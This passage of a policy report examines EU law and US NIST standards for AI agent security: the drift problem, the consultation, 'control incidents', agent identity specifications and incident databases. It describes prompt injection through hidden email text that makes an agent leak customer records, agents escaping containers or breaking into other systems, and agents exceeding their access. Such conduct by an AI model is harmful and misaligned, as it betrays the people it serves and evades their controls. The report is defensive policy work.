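Each "yes" leads to a particular law. The purchasing agent's email and customer-record tools lead to the GDPR. The vendor would also have to consider the Data Act, which governs data from connected devices, if it later added a tool that reads stock levels from connected shelves. The method works because which EU laws apply mostly depends on what an agent does, not on how it works inside. However, it can only identify legal duties that already exist.

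Supporters of new law argue that agents undermine the concepts on which existing law depends. Minssen, in *When 'agentic AI' meets data protection law*, lists consent, purpose limitation and the distinction between personal and non-personal data. The strongest example comes from product law, which assumes that a product changes when its manufacturer changes it. The European Commission's guide to product rules treats updated software as a new product if three conditions hold:

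- The update changes the product's functions, type or performance in a way that the original risk assessment did not anticipate.
- The hazard has changed or the risk has increased.
- Someone makes the modified product available or puts it into service.

A recruitment agent might keep notes on which candidates managers liked and, over six months, come to favour people from two universities. The risk of discrimination would have grown, although nobody had issued an update or supplied a new product. The AI Act's own definition of a substantial modification also requires a change that the original assessment did not foresee. Neither test identifies the day the agent would need a new assessment.

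Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot meet the AI Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace. They described this as the current legal position in April 2026, before the omnibus. Their conclusion may still be right, but the requirements will not apply to a high-risk recruitment agent until December 2027.

The argument against laws specific to AI agents is that legislators would make immature practices mandatory. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that slow legislation tends to regulate the technology that existed when it was drafted. For example, a law from 2025 might well have required a person to approve every action an agent takes, since that looked like the obvious safeguard. Users of Claude Code approve nearly all such requests, so companies would now have to keep a measure that gives little protection and might hesitate to replace it with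 a better one.

Nannini and colleagues report that a working group at ETSI, a European standards body, left browsers with agent functions out of its browser security standard. The group thought there was too little experience with them and the technology was changing too quickly.

Legislators could reduce this risk by requiring a result rather than a technique. For example, they might require that an agent that reads strangers' messages be unable to send personal data to a new recipient without a check that those messages cannot influence. A vendor could comply by using a list of approved recipients, a design such as CaMeL, or a method not yet invented. But a duty that is too general, such as ensuring an "appropriate level of cybersecurity", gives engineers little guidance.

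The example of the purchasing agent supports a narrow addition to the law more than a comprehensive statute on agents. The GDPR already covers the wholesaler, which mainly needs clear guidance and a credible chance of enforcement. The gap in the law is widest for vendors that design an unsafe product but don't handle the data themselves, and for online agents that the Cyber Resilience Act may not cover. Requiring these vendors to let customers restrict an agent's access would close much of this gap, and such restrictions are too well established to become obsolete soon.

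### What regulators lack

Enforcing any of these rules depends on an authority that can investigate an agent. The omnibus calls on the European Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, but leaves the amount to the normal budget process. Member states can be slow even to name an authority. Nannini and colleagues report that the Commission sent formal warnings to ten of them for failing to do so under the Data Governance Act, an earlier digital law.

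Technical staff also need systems and records to examine. The omnibus allows the AI Office to order companies within its remit to give access to their AI systems, explain them and preserve data. The office can fine companies that refuse. But a preservation order cannot recover records that a company has already deleted, and the AI Act requires logging only for high-risk systems.

Companies have a reason besides privacy to keep fewer records. White quotes Justin Webb, a lawyer at Snap, who warns that logs of an agent's decisions may become evidence in lawsuits. A law requiring all vendors to keep a minimum set of records would remove the advantage of keeping none.

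Jurisdiction is divided even within the EU. The AI Office supervises an agent if the same corporate group built both the agent and its general-purpose model, with some exceptions. Our vendor uses another company's model, so a national authority would supervise the agent, the AI Office would supervise the model, and a data protection authority would investigate the leak. The decisive evidence for each authority could belong to a company that another authority oversees.

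The omnibus strengthens cooperation between companies in one respect, by adding fines for suppliers that fail to give the provider of a high-risk system the information and technical access that the AI Act requires. This duty does not cover ordinary business agents, for which it would also be useful.

The law has also started to recognise agents as a technical category. Nannini and colleagues observed that the original AI Act never used the term. The omnibus now includes "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The code will show which assessors are qualified to examine agents, but it creates no new duty for the companies that build them.

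### Research that would help regulators

Legal researchers could find out how much of the supposed gap is real by giving the same 50 agent incidents to lawyers in several countries and asking each lawyer which company owed which duty. If the lawyers agreed, the law would be complicated but workable, and guidance might be enough. If they disagreed mainly about vendors' duties, legislators would know to clarify those.

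A second study could establish the minimum information that the law should require logs to contain. Investigators would try to explain simulated leaks using complete logs, then using logs with one type of information removed. If they still succeeded without the text of customers' messages but failed without the model's version number, a regulator could require logs to include the version number but not the messages.

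Research on drift would need to connect engineering with the legal idea of a modified product. Nannini and colleagues propose saving regular snapshots of an agent's tools, memory and rules, then comparing its behaviour with the behaviour assessors approved. They do not establish how large a difference should trigger a new assessment. Researchers could test thresholds on deliberately altered agents and count the harmful changes each threshold missed and the harmless ones it flagged.

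Researchers could use Spain's guidance to study whether official advice changes what companies do. They could compare how many agents fail the "rule of 2" in Spain and in similar countries whose authorities have published less detailed guidance, ideally by inspecting permissions rather than asking managers. Companies in different countries may use different products, so the comparison would be most informative for firms that use the same agent.

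## Standards and government guidance for agent security

A law can require the purchasing agent's vendor to let customers restrict the agent's access, but it usually doesn't specify how a supplier's ordering system should recognise the agent, or how the wholesaler should describe a leak so that other companies can learn from it. One company cannot settle these questions alone. If the wholesaler invents its own format for stating that an agent may spend up to $5,000 until Friday, suppliers' software won't be able to read it.

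A standard gives all parties the same way to state whom an agent acts for, what it may do and what went wrong. Twenty companies with their own formats would need up to 190 translations, one for each pair. With a shared format, each company has to support only that format.

### Guidance, protocols, catalogues and certificates

People use the word "standard" loosely for documents that do quite different jobs:

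| Document | What it contains | Example | Use to the wholesaler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Advice that readers have to interpret | A government agency's recommendations on agents | Suggests limiting what the agent can open |
| Technical protocol | The exact messages that programs exchange | OAuth 2.0, which lets a person delegate access without sharing a password | Lets the customer database recognise the agent's permissions |
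| Control catalogue | A numbered list of safeguards to select from | NIST's SP 800-53 | Supplies requirements for the contract with the vendor |
| Certification scheme | Requirements, and an outside body that checks them | AIUC-1 | Reduces the testing it has to do itself, if the requirements are good |

The wholesaler may need several of these at once. OAuth works equally well whether the permission covers one address or the whole customer file. A control catalogue can require the narrower permission, but the database can enforce it only if its software supports a suitable protocol.

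NIST writes guidance and control catalogues, and contributes to protocols that other bodies issue. As Cybersecurity Dive points out, NIST is not a regulator, so most private companies are free to ignore its advice.

### The US consultation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, opened a consultation on agent security on 8 January 2026. NIST asked about threats, security practices, ways to assess agents, limits on their environments, and what government and researchers should do. It named nine priority questions for commenters with little time, including one on obstacles to companies adopting security guidelines. It did not prioritize the question about security as a barrier to wider use of agents.

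More than 930 organisations and individuals had commented by the 9 March deadline, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam, who reviewed the filings for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, counted over 80 substantive comments. They do not explain what made a comment substantive. Most of the filings they list come from companies, trade associations and think tanks.

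The official summary, NIST AI 800-5, appeared in May. Riggs and colleagues report wide agreement that agents bring new threats. Commenters wanted the government to offer advice on implementation, help companies share information and promote standards. The summary records these opinions but sets no requirements.

Wallsten and Oh Lam report that the most common position among commenters, which Amazon and Microsoft shared, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of building a new one for agents. Perplexity, the security companies CrowdStrike and Elastic, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, argued for at least one deterministic control outside the model. The measures that commenters recommended most often were least privilege, isolation and monitoring while the agent runs.

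Most of these commenters have something to gain. CrowdStrike and Elastic sell software that could supply outside controls. The Forum's members build models, and outside controls leave part of the security work to agent vendors and deployers. Companies that already follow NIST's frameworks save money if NIST extends them. The commenters are probably still right about outside controls, because adaptive attacks beat all twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

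Commenters agreed less on the details. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, wants agents to run in virtual machines. Containers, the more common alternative, share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw in that core could let an agent escape. Commenters also promoted different designs for agent identity.

Trade associations asked for voluntary guidance, while the Future of Life Institute asked for a mandatory bill of materials for agents. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, argued that overly prescriptive rules could hold back useful agents without making people much safer. TechNet, also a trade association, pointed to aviation, where regulators set outcomes according to risk and leave the design to manufacturers. But aircraft safety rules are binding, so the comparison supports flexible rules better than voluntary ones.

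### Harm caused by an authorised agent

Companies cannot compare incidents until they agree on what counts as one. US federal law defines a cybersecurity incident partly as an event that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information "without lawful authority". NIST uses the same definition in SP 800-61, its guide to incident response. Anthropic told NIST that this definition does not fit cases where an agent does harm using access someone gave it, and Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Microsoft took the same view.

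Anthropic gave three examples. A user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a certain person, meaning only emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes every email that meets either one. An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. Another agent, which is barred from the personnel system, works out employees' salaries from budgets and offer letters that it is allowed to read. This last agent exposes confidential information without opening any confidential file it lacks permission to read. Anthropic adds that all seven sample incidents in SP 800-61 begin with an attacker, so security staff who follow the guide will look for stolen passwords and unusual traffic.

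The objection is sound but slightly overstated, because the full definition also covers violations of a company's security or acceptable-use policies. The salary case would therefore count if a written policy forbade it. The definition still misses cases where nobody wrote a rule, which are likely to be common with agents that act in ways nobody foresaw.

In October, NIST and two federal security agencies, the NSA (National Security Agency) and CISA (Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), set out a new definition in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI in general, because an executive order in September told federal agencies to use the term. CAISI has changed its name to CAISSI to match.

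Under the new definition, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implicit policies, controls or security measures. The word "implicit" covers cases without a written rule. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* distinguishes a control incident, where the AI is the source, from the older term "cybersecurity incident", where a computer system is the target. A successful prompt injection is not in itself a control incident, because an attacker's instruction counts as an instruction.

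Applied to four cases, the two definitions might give these results:

| Case | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal's hidden text makes the purchasing agent send out customer records | Yes, since the criminal had no authority | No, since the agent followed an attacker's instruction |
| A coding agent deletes live files that its user told it to leave alone | Doubtful, since the user gave it the access | Probably |
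| An agent that may not enter the personnel system works out salaries | Only if it breaks a security or use policy | Probably |
| An agent misreads a request to delete emails | Doubtful | Unclear, since the user did ask for a deletion |

The definitions complement each other fairly well, but they depend on the cause of an incident, which companies may not know at first. The wholesaler might learn that a customer file has left the company and then need two weeks to find the white text in the supplier's email that caused it. A reporting form should therefore record the effect first and let the company add the cause later.

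The October document contains ten voluntary practices on preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit badly configured systems, and to limit network access to an approved list where possible. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers.

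Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The practices include coordinating with affected parties and giving outsiders a way to report an incident, but these steps are voluntary for the organisation that runs the agent. A company also needs its own procedure for when a stranger's agent enters its systems.

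### NIST's work on agent identity and controls

In February 2026, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, it supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Its stated aims are confident adoption and American technological dominance. NIST's *CAISI to Host Listening Sessions on Barriers to AI Adoption* describes workshops the centre planned for April on barriers to using AI in healthcare, finance and education. Such workshops are more likely to reveal why a hospital avoids agents than why a hospital that uses one gives it too much access.

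The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a NIST centre that builds demonstrations with commercial products, runs the identity project. The project began with a concept paper on 5 February that proposed to demonstrate identity and authorisation for agents inside companies, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The concept paper drew more than 600 responses. On 27 October, NIST published ten design principles in a blog post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

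Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises NIST's principles. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should intervene when the risks are higher, and the agent should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards and products do not fully meet every principle.

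Many of the parts already exist. An earlier post in the series, NIST's *Back to the Future*, describes specifications that could work together in the purchasing example:

| Specification | What it could add for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| SPIFFE | An identity for the agent's software that other programs can verify |
| OAuth 2.0 | A way for the clerk to delegate access without handing over a password |
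| Rich Authorization Requests | Permissions as narrow as "the address for order 4,107" |
| DPoP | Tokens that work only with a key the agent holds, so a stolen copy is not enough |
| Transaction Tokens | Limits that stay in force when the agent passes work to another agent |
| AuthZEN | A common way for the database to ask a policy service whether to allow a request |

NIST regards OAuth and SPIFFE as foundations that companies can use now, while work continues on carrying limits from one agent to the next. Consumer agents, which often use their owner's password, are further behind. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure sign-in, is in the early stages of exploring ways to tie an agent's credentials to a person.

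These specifications mostly solve different parts of the problem, so the sharper competition is over who vouches for an agent. Wallsten and Oh Lam describe filings from Okta, which sells identity management, and from GoDaddy, which sells web addresses and proposes to anchor each agent's name to one. *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) is from SpruceID, which builds digital credentials and wallets. Each approach has limits. For example, a web address proves who controls an agent's name but not that the owner is honest, so a criminal with a look-alike address could register a valid agent.

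The ten principles describe properties without endorsing a particular product. That avoids favouring one vendor, but two products could satisfy all ten and still be unable to read each other's credentials. The NCCoE still invites comments on a rolling basis on its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page, and it has not yet published the practical guide with worked examples.

Commenters also asked repeatedly for a control overlay, which adapts a catalogue such as SP 800-53 to a particular technology. Before the consultation, NIST had proposed overlays for single agents and for groups of agents in an August 2025 concept paper. SP 800-53 already contains a general control on least privilege. An overlay could make it specific enough to test, for example by barring an agent from opening customer records in any step that handles outside mail.

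### Advice from allied cyber agencies

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its counterparts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand give the most cautious official advice. Their joint guidance recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve no sensitive information, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. It also suggests checking whether the organisation could use a simpler tool or drop the task.

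The guidance assigns duties to developers, vendors and operators. Developers should give each agent its own cryptographic identity and build in points where people can interrupt it. Developers and vendors should test their agents by attacking them, keep full logs by default and restrict tools to an approved list. Vendors and operators should widen an agent's access in phases and make it stop and ask when it is uncertain. They should also decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, rather than leave that decision to the agent. Because vendors and operators share these duties, each can expect the other to act.

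Under this advice, the wholesaler should not have let its agent open the customer file. Many companies already give agents more access than the agencies recommend, since most of the systems Pan and colleagues surveyed handled confidential or sensitive data. Keeping an agent away from sensitive data is still an easy and effective way to reduce risk, but a company that has built its purchasing around an agent is unlikely to give it up because of a recommendation.

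Organisations also have to judge which actions are low-risk by considering their impact, likelihood and reversibility. A manager who wants the agent may underestimate the risk, whereas Spain's "rule of 2" is more definite. The guidance lists more than 90 recommended practices, including some that a small wholesaler could not carry out, such as running several independent monitoring systems that check one another.

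### Why progress is slow

One explanation is that the technology changes faster than committees can write standards. Anthropic's newest models became much harder to hijack between February and September 2026, while around the same time the identity project moved from a concept paper towards a list of principles. A standard based on February's attack rates would already be out of date, but one that limits what an agent can open would still be current because its value does not depend on a particular model.

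Officials can also work fairly quickly. The October practices came out three months after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems, although NIST had already held a workshop on AI incidents in May, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Slow committees also do not explain why companies neglect existing standards. NIST points out that shared passwords and long-lived keys have been a problem in identity management for decades.

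Rivalry between designs could plausibly have delayed identity standards. Sellers promote their own products in the filings, but the filings do not show that this delayed NIST. Commenters also agreed that NIST's existing identity guidelines, SP 800-63, are the right foundation, though incomplete. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, points to a different problem, which is that agents need more detailed answers about permissions than existing systems can give.

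For detailed standards, the third explanation, that nobody knows which controls work, has the most support. Anthropic told NIST that there is no agreed way to measure how much agent security is improving. Researchers at Princeton proposed protocols for evaluating reliability, and argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that work 99.9% to 99.999% of the time. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would fail once a day at the lower figure and once every 100 days at the higher one. A standard cannot sensibly require either figure until testers agree on how to measure it.

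None of these explanations justifies delaying basic security measures. Most commenters wanted tighter limits on access, and several wanted a control outside the model. Companies can build both with existing software. The remaining barrier is that NIST can recommend these measures but has no authority to require them.

### When a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that "voluntary frameworks rarely stay voluntary in effect". After a leak, a court may consider whether a company followed NIST's guidance when deciding if it was negligent. Federal agencies may require their suppliers to follow the same guidance, and insurers may require it of their customers. A vendor that ignores it could then lose lawsuits, contracts and insurance without breaking any law.

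This would help where the guidance is good, because it would give the vendor more reason to add a recipient list. It could also protect the company whose design became the standard. If NIST based its identity guidance on one firm's format, competitors would have to rebuild their products around it and that firm would not. Wallsten and Oh Lam consider identity the clearest example of this danger.

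In the paper's view, large companies have not captured the process so far. The filings came from model developers, cloud companies, identity vendors and others whose interests conflict, and no single layer of the market is concentrated enough for one firm to dictate the result. The paper raises this concern for NIST to examine and does not measure market power or compliance costs.

The outcome-based standards that trade associations prefer would avoid favouring one design, but they can be harder on small developers, who have to prove that their own method works. Following a prescribed method costs less. NIST could combine the two approaches by stating the required result and publishing a free, tested example that satisfies it, while leaving larger firms free to use other methods. Cybersecurity Dive reports that industry groups asked NIST for such reference implementations.

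### Sharing records of flaws and incidents

The defence contractor Lockheed Martin and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, proposed a shared database of AI vulnerabilities, modelled on the public catalogue that security teams use for ordinary software. An entry in that catalogue typically names a product, the affected versions and the flaw. Companies then install a fix. The weakness that OX Security found in software built on MCP fits this format well.

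A hidden instruction to an agent doesn't fit well in a vulnerability database. The same text may work on several companies' models, succeed once in 20 attempts, and still work occasionally after an update. A useful entry would give the versions tested, the numbers of attempts and successes, the tools the agent needed, and any outside control that limited the damage. Publishing the full text would help criminals, so the database's operators could publish a description and release the text only to vetted developers and testers.

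Companies may also worry that exchanging such details with competitors breaks antitrust law. In a 2014 policy statement, US antitrust authorities reassured companies about sharing cyber threat information, but defined it mainly by technical signs such as malicious web addresses. CEI, a think tank that favours light regulation, wants the definition to include prompt injection patterns and signs of poisoned training data, a small change that would remove one reason for companies to withhold this information.

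Unlike a vulnerability database, which lists potential failures, an incident database records those that have occurred. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* proposes incident reporting and software that detects when an agent departs from its authorised purpose, even if its credentials are valid. The October practices are a first step towards incident reporting. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they ask companies to report control incidents and near-misses voluntarily to NIST's centre and the NSA, and to tell the public as early as feasible where appropriate.

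Reports of near-misses could supply some of the missing evidence about controls. For example, a purchasing agent might misread its task and try to email the customer file to an unknown address, only for a list of approved recipients to block the message. A few hundred such reports would show which controls stop which failures. But companies have more reason to report controls that worked than controls that failed, so voluntary reports alone would make controls look more effective than they are. Requiring companies to report severe failures, as CSIS has proposed for some sectors, would correct part of that bias.
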